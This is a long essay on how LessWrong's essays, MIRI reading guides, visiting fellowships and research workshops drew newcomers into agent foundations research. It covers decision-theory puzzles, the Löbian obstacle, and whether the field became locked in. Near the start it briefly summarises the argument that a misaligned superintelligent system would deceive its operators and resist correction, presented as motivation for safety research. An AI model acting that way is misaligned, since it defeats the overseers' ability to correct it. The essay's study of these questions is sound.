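# Essays, workshops and fellowships as routes into agent foundations research

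## Agent foundations, and what it means for a field to be locked in

Agent foundations is a branch of AI alignment research that tries to define an ideal reasoner and decision-maker mathematically, as groundwork for making advanced AI safe. Its main early home was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, called the Singularity Institute until 2013. Many newcomers found the subject through a few connected channels, first essays on the blog Overcoming Bias (from 2006) and the forum LessWrong (from 2009), and later workshops, local study groups and summer fellowships. Some went on to work on the problems they found there. The channels may have gathered people who were already attracted to these problems, or they may have made the problems attractive and then made it awkward to leave. Telling which explanation is right takes some knowledge of the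 research and the reasons its founders gave for it.

The alignment problem is how to build highly capable AI systems that reliably pursue goals people would endorse. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), MIRI's technical agenda, argues that this is difficult because nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources. A system much smarter than its makers, with a goal slightly different from the one they intended, would have reason to take resources that people are using, deceive its operators and resist correction, even if it had no humanlike desire for power.

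### The six parts of the agenda

Four of the agenda's six topics concern how to design a system that reliably pursues whatever goal it has, even in situations its programmers never imagined.

- Realistic world-models. Standard theories of ideal learning place the learner outside its environment, whereas a real computer is part of the world it is learning about. Such a learner must also be able to locate its goal (diamonds, say) inside its own model of physics, and locate it again when it adopts a better model.
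- Decision theory. A deterministic program will take exactly one action, so it is unclear what "would happen" if it took another, and hence unclear what makes an action the best one available.
- Logical uncertainty. Someone can know exactly how a complicated machine works and still not have worked out what it will do. Ordinary probability theory has no room for this, because it assumes that a reasoner knows every consequence of what it knows.
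- Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge. A system that builds a smarter successor cannot compute in advance everything the successor will do, so it needs some other ground for trusting it. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem stands in the way: a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot prove its own consistency, and so cannot easily vouch for a successor that reasons as it does.

The remaining topics are error tolerance and value specification. Error tolerance is the search for systems that accept correction. A toy version of the problem is to find preferences that make an agent shut down when somebody presses a button, but give it no incentive to cause or prevent the press. Value specification is the problem of how a system could learn what its operators want. A system trained on examples of happy people labelled "good" might learn to manufacture smiling animatronics, because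 those also fit the examples.

According to the Issawiki page *Agent foundations*, the term first covered the whole agenda, but MIRI worked mostly on the reliability topics, which it called "highly reliable agent designs", and some people probably came to use the two names interchangeably. Researchers later regrouped much of the same material under the heading "embedded agency".

### Two identical programs and a prisoner's dilemma

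The decision-theory topic contains the puzzle that newcomers were most likely to meet early. Two copies of one deterministic program sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each must cooperate or defect, each cares only about its own payoff, and each knows that the other is an exact copy. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, use these payoffs, with the row program's payoff first:

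| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Program cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Program defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In causal decision theory, the standard academic account, an agent compares its options by what each would cause. Nothing that happens in one room physically affects the other, so the agent assigns a probability *p* to its copy cooperating and holds *p* constant while it compares its own two acts. Cooperating yields 2 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, for an expected payoff of 2*p*. Defecting yields 3 with probability *p* and 1 otherwise, for an expected payoff of 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1. Defecting is better by exactly 1 whatever *p* is. Both copies reason this way, so both defect and each gets 1.

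Soares and Fallenstein say the mistake is holding *p* constant. The two programs perform the same computation on the same input, so one cannot cooperate while the other defects, and two of the four cells in the table are unreachable. (*Can you control the past* describes a version in which the copy faces an identical room, with the same whiteboard and markers.) The remaining outcomes are mutual cooperation, worth 2, and mutual defection, worth 1. An agent that treats its choice as the output of the algorithm both copies are running will cooperate, for purely selfish reasons.

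Cooperation can still be the better choice when the copy is imperfect. Suppose the other player matches the agent's choice 90% of the time. An agent that takes the link into account expects 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 from cooperating and 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 from defecting. With these payoffs, cooperating is better whenever the match rate exceeds 75%. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses larger payoffs: $1,000,000 each for mutual cooperation, $1,000 each for mutual defection, and $1,001,000 for a lone defector, whose partner gets nothing. There the break-even match rate is barely above one half. Causal reasoners still defect, so a pair of exact twins gets $1,000 each.

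Evidential decision theory tells an agent to choose whichever act would be the best news. An agent that follows it cooperates with a twin, but is also misled by correlations that have nothing to do with the choice. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a trading program that sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the program perfectly, sends it a demand for $100 million only if there is no scandal and the program will pay, or there is a scandal and it will refuse. An evidential program that receives the demand pays because paying would be a sign that there is no scandal, even though paying does nothing to prevent one. Its average loss is about $100.2 million, against $0.6 million for a program that always refuses.

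MIRI's researchers wanted a theory that respects the link between two runs of the same algorithm but ignores mere correlation. Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory, under which an agent asks which output of its own decision procedure would have the best results. The theory has not been fully formalized. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged in 2015 that nobody had given a satisfactory account of what follows from supposing that a deterministic algorithm returns something it does not in fact return. It is also unclear what counts as a copy, since the same algorithm might be running in a different programming language.

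Philosophers also disagree about whether cooperation is the right answer. Many decision theorists hold that defecting against one's exact copy is rational, because the defector does better whatever the copy does. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical review, traces the argument for the new theory to the prior claim that a pattern of behaviour is rational if it is good for the agent who has it. Someone who rejects that claim can accept all the arithmetic above and still defect.

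MIRI took an interest in the puzzle because a program can meet copies of itself and other parties can predict it by reading its source code, which is mostly not true of people. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an AI system could end up in a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who might predict it with 90% accuracy. They also argue that a clever system would only partly repair its own decision theory. A causal reasoner that can rewrite itself before somebody copies it will rewrite itself to cooperate, because that raises its payoff from 1 to 2. If its first chance comes after the copying, it treats the copy's rewriting as independent of its own and doesn't change itself. The flaw can therefore survive self-improvement, and anyone who holds the original source code could exploit it.

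Some people who already knew the puzzles did not see this connection. In *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, Soares wrote that after explaining the agenda to outsiders, he heard from a few who had seen plenty of decision theory on LessWrong but had not understood how it related to the agenda. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that readers could become interested in the problems well before they had any safety argument for working on them.

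### The case for starting with theory

The agenda's general argument is that testing cannot establish the safety of a system smarter than its testers. Soares and Fallenstein cite a 2002 experiment in which a genetic algorithm, meant to evolve an oscillating circuit, turned a circuit board's tracks into a radio and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. A simulation containing only the features the experimenters thought relevant would never have revealed that solution. They argue that confidence in a system outside its test environment requires knowing exactly what problem it is solving and why it should be expected to solve it.

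They use chess to illustrate how such knowledge arrives. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows of necessity from the one before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly by searching the tree of possible moves. Nobody could run that search in full, and Deep Blue did not beat the world champion until 46 years later, but practical chess programs grew out of Shannon's concepts. In *MIRI's Approach*, Soares uses the example to choose problems, by asking what we could not solve even if the challenge were far simpler. For instance, nobody knows how to write a program that would make as much diamond as possible, even given a computer the size of Jupiter to run it on. He takes this as a sign that we lack concepts, and not just computing power.

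MIRI kept the problems raised by this question that mathematicians could work on immediately, that few other people were studying, and that nobody could safely hand over to an AI system. Soares and Fallenstein add that the missing theory might not appear in the ordinary course of research, because causal reasoning, despite its faults, could be good enough to build a superhuman system that its builders did not understand.

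How much this argument proves depends on the version. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, found proponents using four, sometimes without making clear which. The mildest is that the work is somewhat useful for understanding safety. A stronger one, which MIRI called deconfusion, is that alignment is hopeless until researchers are less confused about what agents are, much as a Moon rocket would be hopeless without calculus. The third is that the work will produce a theory precise enough to build at least one aligned system from the ground up. The fourth is that the theory will be precise enough to predict any system, including those that other people built by methods nobody understands. Rice and Manheim compare the gap between these last two to the gap between "there exists" and "for all". Only the mildest version treats other research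 agendas as equals. The other three make agent foundations a precondition of success. From here on, "agent-foundations framing" refers to this claim that alignment depends first on resolving basic confusions about agents.

Prosaic alignment is based on a different guess about the future, that advanced AI will come from methods much like today's machine learning, with no fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. If so, researchers can already study something close to advanced AI, and the urgent task is to find training methods that produce systems that do what people want. Paul Christiano was the best-known early proponent of this approach. In his proposal, iterated amplification, people supervise a learning system on progressively harder tasks with the help of AI assistants. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, one practical consequence of the difference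 was that Christiano cared more about aligned systems that could compete with unaligned ones, while MIRI was more willing to settle for a system with very narrow capabilities.

The two sides disagree about whether anyone can align a system that nobody understands in theory. MIRI's researchers doubted it. A prosaic researcher can reply that "no training method will ever work" is very hard to establish because it is a claim about all possible methods, and that a serious attempt would at least show where the obstacle lies. The chess example does not settle the matter, since Soares and Fallenstein grant that application came before theory in many fields. Newcomers must therefore choose what to work on for several years based on a premise they cannot test, and which they probably got from whoever introduced them to the subject.

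### How an entry channel can shape the choice of problem

An entry channel is any essay series, course, workshop, group or fellowship through which a newcomer reaches alignment research. It can influence that choice by teaching people which questions are basic, which are details, and what a good answer would look like. It can also influence it through admission. If organisers choose applicants who already think decision theory matters, the participants will agree with one another at the end even if nobody learned anything. And a channel can supply colleagues and jobs, which affect what a person works on long after they have forgotten the lectures.

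*A Guide to MIRI's Research*, Soares's reading guide for aspiring researchers, shows all of this in one document. It tells students what to study, from set theory to particular papers on each topic in the agenda, but leaves other texts to justify those topics. It points them to an online forum for researchers who are "already on the same page". It also explains that people usually joined MIRI's staff by attending a workshop and building a relationship with the team, or by making progress on the agenda independently and reporting their results. The guide was open about its purpose, and there is nothing sinister in an institute recruiting people who have shown they can do its work. But a student who followed it to the end would have acquired the framing, the contacts and the prospect of a salary together, so it would be hard to tell which of them kept the student working on logical uncertainty.

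### Lock-in, and how one would recognise it

A research direction is locked in when people stay in it because its earlier adoption made leaving difficult, even though its merits no longer justify staying. People who stay because the problems are still the best ones available are not locked in, however much they have invested. If a direction has lost its merits but people can leave freely, they can be expected to leave.

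Popularity alone is therefore poor evidence that a field is locked in. If everyone who attends a summer school in logic goes on to do logic, the school may have changed nobody's mind, since people who dislike logic don't apply. A direction can also stay popular because it keeps producing results. And a small group can be locked in to a direction that the rest of the field ignores, so unpopularity doesn't rule out lock-in. Four tests give better evidence.

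Entrants' choice of problem may depend on the channel they came through as well as the interests they arrived with. A programme's graduates share views partly because of who got in (a selection effect) and partly because of what the programme changed (a teaching effect). The proportion of alumni working on agent foundations doesn't separate the two. The most informative comparison would be between people a programme narrowly accepted and equally keen people it narrowly turned away. Failing that, a record of what participants believed before they arrived would help, as would cases of people who came in with other plans and changed them.

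Leaving the field may be hard for a researcher who has spent years on provability logic, which few employers want, or whose friends, housing and income are tied to one community. But much of the preparation that Soares recommended (probability theory, statistics, an introductory course in machine learning) is useful almost anywhere. If many people have moved to other work without losing their standing or their livelihood, that is evidence against lock-in.

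To tell whether criticism changes the agenda, one would look for topics that researchers dropped, or claims they weakened, after somebody pointed out a flaw. This test is hard to apply because MIRI deliberately chose problems that few others were studying. Rice and Manheim note that none of the academic disciplines the work touches has embraced or fully evaluated it, so the lack of outside response is weak evidence about its quality. The reason for a change also matters. By the time of *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Soares and Yudkowsky had come to believe that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at all at its current level of cognitive ability. That is a very large change of course, but not an admission that the critics of agent foundations were right.

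Lock-in does the most damage when a favoured direction takes people whom rival approaches needed. In a field with few newcomers, a channel that sends most of them to one agenda could hold back the others for years. If people were freely joining prosaic alignment and other approaches over the same period, any lock-in would mainly harm the individuals who stayed too long with the favoured one.

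## 2006–2012: LessWrong's essays as a first curriculum

The earliest route into agent foundations research was a blog, which had no admissions process. In November 2006 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, became the main contributors to Overcoming Bias. According to the EA Forum's entry on LessWrong, Yudkowsky founded the site in March 2009 and used his old posts as its first content. He grouped the essays into series to be read in order, which readers came to call the Sequences.

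*Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives the Institute's original mission as creating a "Friendly, self-improving" AI, whose goals would still be good for people as it improved itself. It also records that in April 2003, before he began blogging, Yudkowsky told a mailing list that the Institute needed bright programmers and that he was planning a book on rationality to attract talent. He wrote blog posts first because, as he explains on his website, he had found that he wrote much faster that way.

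Yudkowsky explains his motive in *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes* (2009). After years of getting bogged down, he wrote, he "explicitly recursed on the job of creating rationalists". (Programmers recurse when they put a task on hold to solve a smaller one that it depends on.) He hoped to find AI researchers among his readers, but he expected many of the rationalists to have no interest in his project, and said that was fine. Supporters of atheism or marijuana legalization would also gain from a more rational public, so he wanted the various causes to share teaching material and mostly keep quiet about which of them was best. By 2011 he was saying that the Institute had grown faster and attracted more interesting people since he started explaining the basics.

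### From probability to AI

On *Overcoming Bias*, Yudkowsky (2008) described the material as "heavily interdependent", suggested reading it in chronological order and linked to a graph showing which posts relied on which. Readers who came for the AI posts therefore had a reason to start with the ones on human error.

According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Article summaries*, Yudkowsky began by arguing that accurate beliefs help with anything else a person cares about, and that biases are obstacles to accuracy that come from our own mental machinery. Calling something an error requires a standard of correctness, and his was Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence.

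Eliezer Yudkowsky's *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayesian Reasoning* (2003) works through a medical test. One percent of the women screened have breast cancer. The test is positive for 80% of those who have it and for 9.6% of those who don't. Out of 10,000 women, 80 have cancer and test positive, while about 950 test positive without having it. A woman who tests positive therefore has an 80 in 1,030 chance of having cancer, or 7.8%, and most people guess far higher. If evidence determines how strongly one should believe something, then any good reasoner, human or machine, must be approximating the same calculation. A reader who accepted this also accepted that ideal reasoning can be described mathematically.

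Yudkowsky also made the mathematics exciting. In *The Level Above Mine* (2008), he recalled that the physicist E. T. Jaynes's book on probability first gave him a "sense of formidability from mathematical arguments", because Jaynes demolished the supposed paradoxes of Bayesian reasoning. This appealed to a certain kind of ambitious student and probably left many others uninterested.

Yudkowsky next turned to intelligence, which he treated as optimization, the ability to steer the world towards outcomes that rank high in some order of preference. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) he proposed to measure it by how small a fraction of possible outcomes rank at least as high as the one the system achieves. If there are 1,024 equally likely outcomes and a machine brings about the one it ranks highest, it has exerted 10 bits of optimization, because 1,024 is 2 to the power of 10. A machine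 that only achieves an outcome somewhere in the top half has exerted 1 bit. The measure works for any preferences, so a highly intelligent system won't necessarily be kind. It also doesn't explain how a machine could represent its preferences, or keep them while rewriting itself, and those questions later became part of the Institute's technical agenda.

In 2008, readers of the same blog also saw Hanson, an economist, argue at length against the forecast that went with this picture. He and Yudkowsky took turns writing posts, which MIRI later reprinted as a book. Yudkowsky's *Recursive Self-Improvement* and *Hard Takeoff* (a takeoff is a rapid rise in AI capability) appear there among Hanson posts such as *Test Near, Apply Far* and *Beware Hockey-Stick Plans*.

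The essays on value explain why it is hard to give a powerful optimizer a sensible goal. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) describes a device that makes any specified outcome more likely. Its owner asks it to get his trapped mother far from the centre of a burning building, and the gas main explodes and hurls her body clear. Adding "alive" to the wish doesn't solve the problem, since she could survive with terrible injuries. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky considers a future whose designers captured every human value except boredom, and whose inhabitants might replay one excellent experience for ever.

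Much of the earlier material prepared readers for an argument about AI, though many surely enjoyed the posts on evolutionary biology for their own sake. People who heard about Friendly AI tended to propose an "amazingly simple utility function" (a rule that scores outcomes) within minutes. *The penultimate book of rationality* (2018), a reader's summary, reports that Yudkowsky had to write his series on evolution, lost purposes and runaway enthusiasm for a single idea before he could explain what was wrong with such proposals.

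*Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008) extended the argument to decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, a superintelligence called Omega offers a player two boxes. The transparent box contains $1,000, and the opaque box contains $1 million if Omega predicted that the player would take only that box, or nothing if it predicted that the player would take both. Omega has always been right so far, and it has already left. If it is right with probability *q*, taking only the opaque box is worth *q* × $1,000,000 on average, and taking both is worth (1 − *q*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking only the opaque box therefore has the higher average payoff whenever *q* is above 0.5005.

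As in the twin prisoner's dilemma, a causal decision theorist replies that the contents of the boxes can no longer change, so taking both always gains an extra $1,000. Yudkowsky answered that rational agents ought to win, and that a theory whose followers reliably get only $1,000 needs replacing. He did not supply the replacement in that essay, so readers were left with a concrete problem and a reason to think humanity's survival might depend on solving it.

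A reader could accept every essay up to this point without drawing that conclusion, and decide instead to study neuroscience or existing learning systems. Later critics also questioned the assumption that advanced AI would resemble an ideal agent. But mathematical work was the only kind of next step for which the Sequences supplied worked examples.

### Readers who became contributors

Within weeks of LessWrong's opening, readers were posting problems of their own. In Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), Omega, a predictor, tosses a fair coin. On heads, it pays $10,000 to anyone it predicts would have handed over $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails, and Omega asks for the $100. Paying gains nothing now, but before the toss a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, compared with $0 for a policy of refusing.

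That summer Yudkowsky outlined timeless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory. An agent that follows it treats Omega's prediction as another run of its own algorithm, so it takes one box and gets the million. But it revises its beliefs before it chooses, so once it has seen tails, it ignores the heads branch and keeps its $100.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, suggested a way round this in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). In his updateless decision theory, the agent keeps considering possibilities that its observations have ruled out. It works out which response to each observation would do best on average across all the worlds it originally considered possible, then acts on that plan. This agent pays Omega. However, it stays bound to its original probabilities, even if they were poor. Dai's theory also inherits the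 older problem of saying what would happen if a deterministic program did something it does not do.

Vladimir Slepnev, another reader, took up that difficulty in 2010 with toy programs that choose an action by searching for proofs about each action's consequences. By 2012 Benja Fallenstein, who later wrote MIRI's technical agenda with Soares, was posting on LessWrong about how a self-modifying system could trust its own proofs. None of them needed a laboratory or a degree in the subject to take part. Someone could describe a new problem in a few paragraphs and get a counterexample the same evening. Readers who joined in were already doing the research, which probably did more to keep them involved than any essay about its importance.

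*The final book of rationality* (2018) points out that the computer scientist Gary Drescher reached similar conclusions about decision theory in his book *Good and Real*. Because Drescher was outside the Institute, this is modest evidence that the puzzles were interesting in their own right.

### The visiting fellows

In the summer of 2009, 15 LessWrong readers gathered in a big house in Santa Clara, California, under the auspices of the Singularity Institute, according to Anna Salamon's *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* (2009). The post invited more people to come at any time of year. The Institute offered them room, board and, if necessary, airfare, but no other stipend. *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* (2010) says that by spring 2010 fellows could stay for between a week and three months.

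The programme covered more than decision theory. *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, the LessWrong version of the announcement, listed research on decision theory and "other non-dangerous aspects of the foundations of AI" first among its sample projects, but fellows could also improve the LessWrong wiki, make videos about AI risk, publicize a forecasting website or write papers on the economics of AI software. A later notice, *Call for Volunteers*, sought people who could teach the fellows yoga or the Alexander technique, a method of improving posture and movement.

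Salamon wanted people who were capable, seriously aspired to rationality and were passionate about reducing existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival. She counted "dazzling brilliance at math or philosophy" as a bonus, along with any difference from the typical LessWrong reader. So she selected for concern about humanity's future, not for a view about how to solve alignment. A software developer from Sweden who had spent five weeks at the Institute in 2009 told readers of the call that they didn't need to agree with its beliefs, because the fellows would discuss any disagreement as thoroughly as anyone could want.

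The Institute had earlier put some people off less deliberately. Several commenters said that an old document about the programmers it hoped to hire described people so exceptional that they concluded they would be useless to the Institute, except perhaps as donors. Salamon knew of more than one brilliant person who had never got in touch for fear of not being good enough, and she asked doubtful readers to write anyway. Self-confidence, or indifference to rejection, may have mattered as much as interest in the problems in determining who came.

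The fellows' accounts suggest that the programme changed people. The Swedish developer mentions website work, a lot of reading, and long conversations about "weird forms of decision theories and counter-factual everything". Another former fellow came away feeling he understood the field of existential risk and AI, where before he had been guessing. One commenter who had not yet attended had read many of the essays, but said "the seriousness just never really hit my brain" until he realized that people were working on these problems. However, all of these comments appeared under recruitment notices, where a disappointed visitor had little reason to post.

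The Institute also hired from its interns. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* (2011), Muehlhauser describes going from intern to researcher to head of the organization. As an intern he spent over a hundred hours helping to write its first strategic plan. His case shows how open the Institute was to newcomers, but he rose through management, so it offers little evidence about whether the essays produced theorists.

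### Who read the essays, and what they did with them

The best figures on readership come from LessWrong's own surveys. The survey described in *2011 Survey Results* had 1,090 respondents, and all but eight of them appear in its breakdown of how much of the Sequences people had read (the shares are of all 1,090):

| Amount read | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Never looked | 89 | 8.2% |
| A quick glance | 234 | 21.5% |
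| About a quarter | 170 | 15.6% |
| About half | 169 | 15.5% |
| About three quarters | 167 | 15.3% |
| Almost all | 253 | 23.2% |

More than half of the survey respondents, 589 people, had read at least half of LessWrong's essays, which is remarkable given that the essays were posted almost daily for two years. Only 43 respondents, or 3.9%, did any kind of AI work. Even if all 43 had read that much and studied ideal agents, they would have made up about 7% of the 589. Asked which existential risk they feared most, 16.5% of respondents chose unfriendly AI and 17.8% chose an engineered pandemic.

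These numbers support the view that the essays were a general education in reasoning, which most readers used for other things or simply enjoyed. Yudkowsky wrote in 2015 that he had meant to help people solve big, difficult problems, and he regretted paying so little attention to everyday life. LessWrong also describes *Rationality: A-Z*, an edited collection of the essays, in broad terms, as an introduction to ideas behind the site, MIRI, the Center for Applied Rationality (which teaches reasoning techniques) and much of effective altruism, the movement to find the most effective ways of doing good. The people Soares later met, who knew plenty of LessWrong decision theory but had not connected it with AI safety, also fit this view.

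But even if only a tiny proportion of readers became agent-foundations researchers, nearly all agent-foundations researchers could have been readers first. A field of a few dozen people needs very few recruits, and 43% of the 2011 respondents were still students who had yet to choose a career.

To look for signs that the site had changed its readers' opinions, one commenter combined karma (the site's reputation score), time in the community and amount of the Sequences read into a single measure of attachment for 822 of the respondents. The more attached respondents were more likely to rank unfriendly AI as the top risk. They also gave higher odds to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, for which Yudkowsky had argued at length. These correlations could mean that the essays persuaded readers, or that people who already agreed read further and stayed longer. But the more attached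 respondents had not simply absorbed Yudkowsky's opinions. He was a prominent advocate of cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them, yet they gave it lower odds of working, even though more of them had signed up or were considering it.

Readers' answers to Newcomb's problem are ambiguous in the same way. In late 2012, 61% of 1,195 LessWrong readers said they would take one box and 7% said they would take both, while the rest were unsure or didn't answer. Professional philosophers who answered a 2009 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers leaned towards taking both. Yudkowsky's essays may have persuaded readers to take one box, or people who already found that choice obvious may have been more likely to enjoy the essays.

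No later survey can settle this, because respondents chose whether to answer and nobody surveyed the people who read a few essays, disliked them and left. It is also unsafe to compare one year's readers with another's, because turnout varied so much. *2022 Survey Results* lists 166 respondents for 2009, 3,083 for 2016 and 61 for 2020.

Reading the essays took little beyond time, and a reader who lost interest could stop, but the fellowship could lead to commitments that were harder to reverse. After his five weeks in 2009, the developer from Sweden returned to the Institute's house that autumn and looked for a programming job in the Bay Area, partly to earn money to donate and partly to live closer to the Institute's projects.

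## 2012–2019: Reading lists, research workshops and local groups

The Sequences could convince a reader that humanity's survival depended on logic and decision theory, but they did not teach enough of either subject to do research in it. From 2012 the Institute helped readers go further by publishing reading lists, holding workshops where people who had done the reading could attempt the open problems, and paying the expenses of local groups. A newcomer could go from reading the essays to a job this way, as Nate Soares did in a little over a year.

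### From a course list to a salary

Louie Helm of the Singularity Institute first thought Friendly AI was a programming problem. By the time he posted *Course recommendations for friendliness* on LessWrong, he thought it was "mostly a math problem", because nobody had yet formalized most of the theory of self-reference and decision-making that it would need. His list was still broad, with subjects including cognitive science, human bias, discrete mathematics, set theory, logic, and quantum and parallel computing. It gave university course numbers for people who wanted to take classes. He included functional programming, a style that makes it easier for a machine to check that a program is correct, because he hoped programmers would use it for the first self-modifying AIs.

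Helm also used the list to recruit. He asked anyone who had already taken most of the subjects to write to him, since the Institute rarely heard from such people. When a commenter who knew some of the pure mathematics asked whether to get in touch, the reply included details of summer internships.

Other commenters disputed the syllabus. One wanted it to include game theory and voting theory, which an AI would need to deal with other agents or combine many people's preferences. Another thought researchers should study what human values are and how the brain implements them. Helm said he would have recommended plenty of philosophy and psychology courses if most of them weren't "so horribly wrong". He regretted having to send people to a blog to learn philosophy, and knew it looked odd to outsiders. The essays therefore remained part of the training even for people who had moved on to textbooks.

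Soares, the list's most successful student, had wanted to save the world since he was fourteen. By 2013 he had degrees in computer science and economics and was a programmer at Google in Seattle. He read the Sequences around the start of that year and began donating to MIRI in the summer. From 11 August he studied before work, at lunch and in the evenings. In eighteen weeks he spent a little under 500 hours on some of MIRI's papers and seven textbooks, five of which he finished.

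The hardest of the books was about model theory, the study of which mathematical structures satisfy a given set of axioms. In *On learning difficult things*, written ten weeks into the project, Soares describes reading each chapter about three times. He worked through the symbols on the first reading, understood what the theorems meant on the second, and didn't see why anyone would want to prove them until the third. He lost hours at a time to small misreadings that a friend could have corrected in seconds. His main advice was to study with someone else, which he had been unable to do because nobody he knew had the time.

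MIRI invited Nate Soares to the first two days of its December 2013 workshop and said he could stay longer if those days went well. He stayed, and helped Benja Fallenstein with a result about self-modifying agents. Within weeks he was a research associate, meaning an unpaid collaborator. He joined the staff full time in April 2014 and became MIRI's executive director in June 2015.

It is hard to say how much of this the reading caused. Soares had taught himself some type theory and loved information theory long before he heard of MIRI, so he was already close to the subject. But he had also decided against a career in mathematics, because he thought saving the world would take charisma, economics and money. The essays and the course list did change what he worked on. However, his is one unusually successful case, and people who start the reading and give up seldom write about it.

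### The research guide

Late in 2014 Soares replaced Helm's list with *A Guide to MIRI's Research*. When MIRI announced the guide, it had not finished the technical agenda, which was to explain why its research problems mattered, and had released only one of the supporting papers. Soares had written his sketches of the problems for people who were already extending MIRI "significant charity". Students therefore had a reading guide at least a few weeks before MIRI published its full case for studying the problems.

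The guide was much narrower than Helm's list. Helm made his list before MIRI concentrated on technical questions, and chose subjects that seemed somewhat relevant to Friendly AI. Soares covered only what a reader needed to follow MIRI's work at the time. He dropped algorithms, numerical analysis, quantum computing, parallel computing and machine learning. He kept set theory, computability and logic, probability, and graphical models, which are diagrams that show how uncertain quantities depend on one another.

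Soares also wanted readers to know John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that an agent whose preferences meet a few consistency rules will act as if maximizing the average value of some utility function. All of MIRI's research areas used this idea. When a commenter asked about its limits, Soares estimated about a 15% chance that it would prove inadequate.

A student could read these basics in any order, then pick one of five topics and read its papers roughly in sequence. The topics were decision theory, logical uncertainty, value learning, corrigibility (the problem of building a system that accepts correction) and tiling agents (agents that can rewrite themselves repeatedly with good reason to trust each new version). Some of these topics had very few papers. Corrigibility was so new that one or two papers would bring a reader up to date, so an able student could reach unsolved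 problems within weeks, which is almost impossible in an established branch of mathematics.

Soares then said that perhaps the shortest path to being hired was for the student to work through the reading, go to a few meetings of the nearest local group, and then show at one or two MIRI workshops that they could contribute.

### The missing AI textbook

One reader on LessWrong noticed that the guide listed no books on AI. Soares answered that knowing what modern AI can do was nice, but "doesn't have too much relevance to the current open technical FAI [Friendly AI] problems".

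A second reader, who was trying to build a general AI in his spare time, found this hard to take seriously. He argued that every real AI program simplifies the theory behind it, and that a theory of safety is useless if those simplifications break its assumptions. He drew an analogy with search algorithms. If there are ten choices at every step and the solution is six steps away, a search from the start may have to examine about a million paths, while searches from both ends that meet in the middle examine about 2,000. He thought MIRI should likewise work backwards from buildable systems as well as forwards from first principles.

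Soares replied that MIRI was still trying to define "friendly" precisely enough to recognize a friendly design, and was not yet searching for one. He returned to the chess example, since Shannon had not needed to know the programming tricks of 1950. Another commenter pointed out that Shannon at least knew the rules of chess. If practical AI research showed that utility functions were the wrong way to describe decision-making, theorists unaware of that result could spend years on a framework that would never give a useful answer, even with unlimited computing power.

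Soares accepted much of this. He agreed that other approaches to safety would make far more use of existing AI, but said MIRI had only three full-time researchers and could not try everything. He claimed only that MIRI's approach was promising and did not require knowledge of modern AI. That is a reasonable defence of the reading list, but a student could follow the list to the edge of research on tiling agents without learning how any existing AI system worked, and would then be badly placed to notice if the approach was not promising.

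A commenter in the same thread suggested that MIRI recommended mathematics because it was full of mathematicians, just as a company full of C# programmers will recommend C#. Another replied that this was backwards, because MIRI had advertised for mathematicians after finding that its problems were mathematical. Both could be true, since MIRI may have hired mathematicians for a good reason at first and later had trouble seeing problems that mathematicians couldn't solve.

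In response to the criticism, Soares soon put a standard AI textbook near the bottom of the guide. A later version adds statistics and machine learning and describes knowledge of modern AI as "important to put this work in context". In September 2016 he added a note about MIRI's new machine-learning agenda, but the theoretical reading barely changed after 2015.

The notes at the top changed much more. By March 2019 MIRI was advising people with a background in computing to apply for its new workshops on AI risk and for engineering jobs, neither of which required familiarity with its research. Those who still wanted theory could try a set of exercises on fixed-point theorems, which give conditions under which a function must map some point to itself. By June 2022 MIRI was hiring less and was referring people with further questions to Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research.

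### What happened at a research workshop

MIRI's *Research Workshops* page lists dates, topics and participants, starting with an eight-day meeting of four people in Berkeley in November 2012. The second workshop, in April 2013, had 12 participants and lasted three weeks, and the others that year lasted a week each. From 2015, most were three-day weekends with about ten people. Anyone could apply, but Soares warned applicants that places were limited and that there were long gaps between workshops.

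The early workshops concentrated on the Löbian obstacle, a precise form of an agent's difficulty in trusting its successor. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove that the action is safe. To approve a successor that follows the same rule and reasons in the same way, it has to know that whatever the successor proves is true. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb rules this out, because a consistent formal system that can express arithmetic can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements it can already prove.

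At the first workshop, the participants tried to get around a related theorem by Alfred Tarski, which proves that no such system can define truth for its own sentences. They replaced true and false with probabilities, and allowed the system to describe its own probabilities to within any margin of error, but never exactly. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that some assignment of probabilities describes itself correctly in this sense, but does not give a method for computing it.

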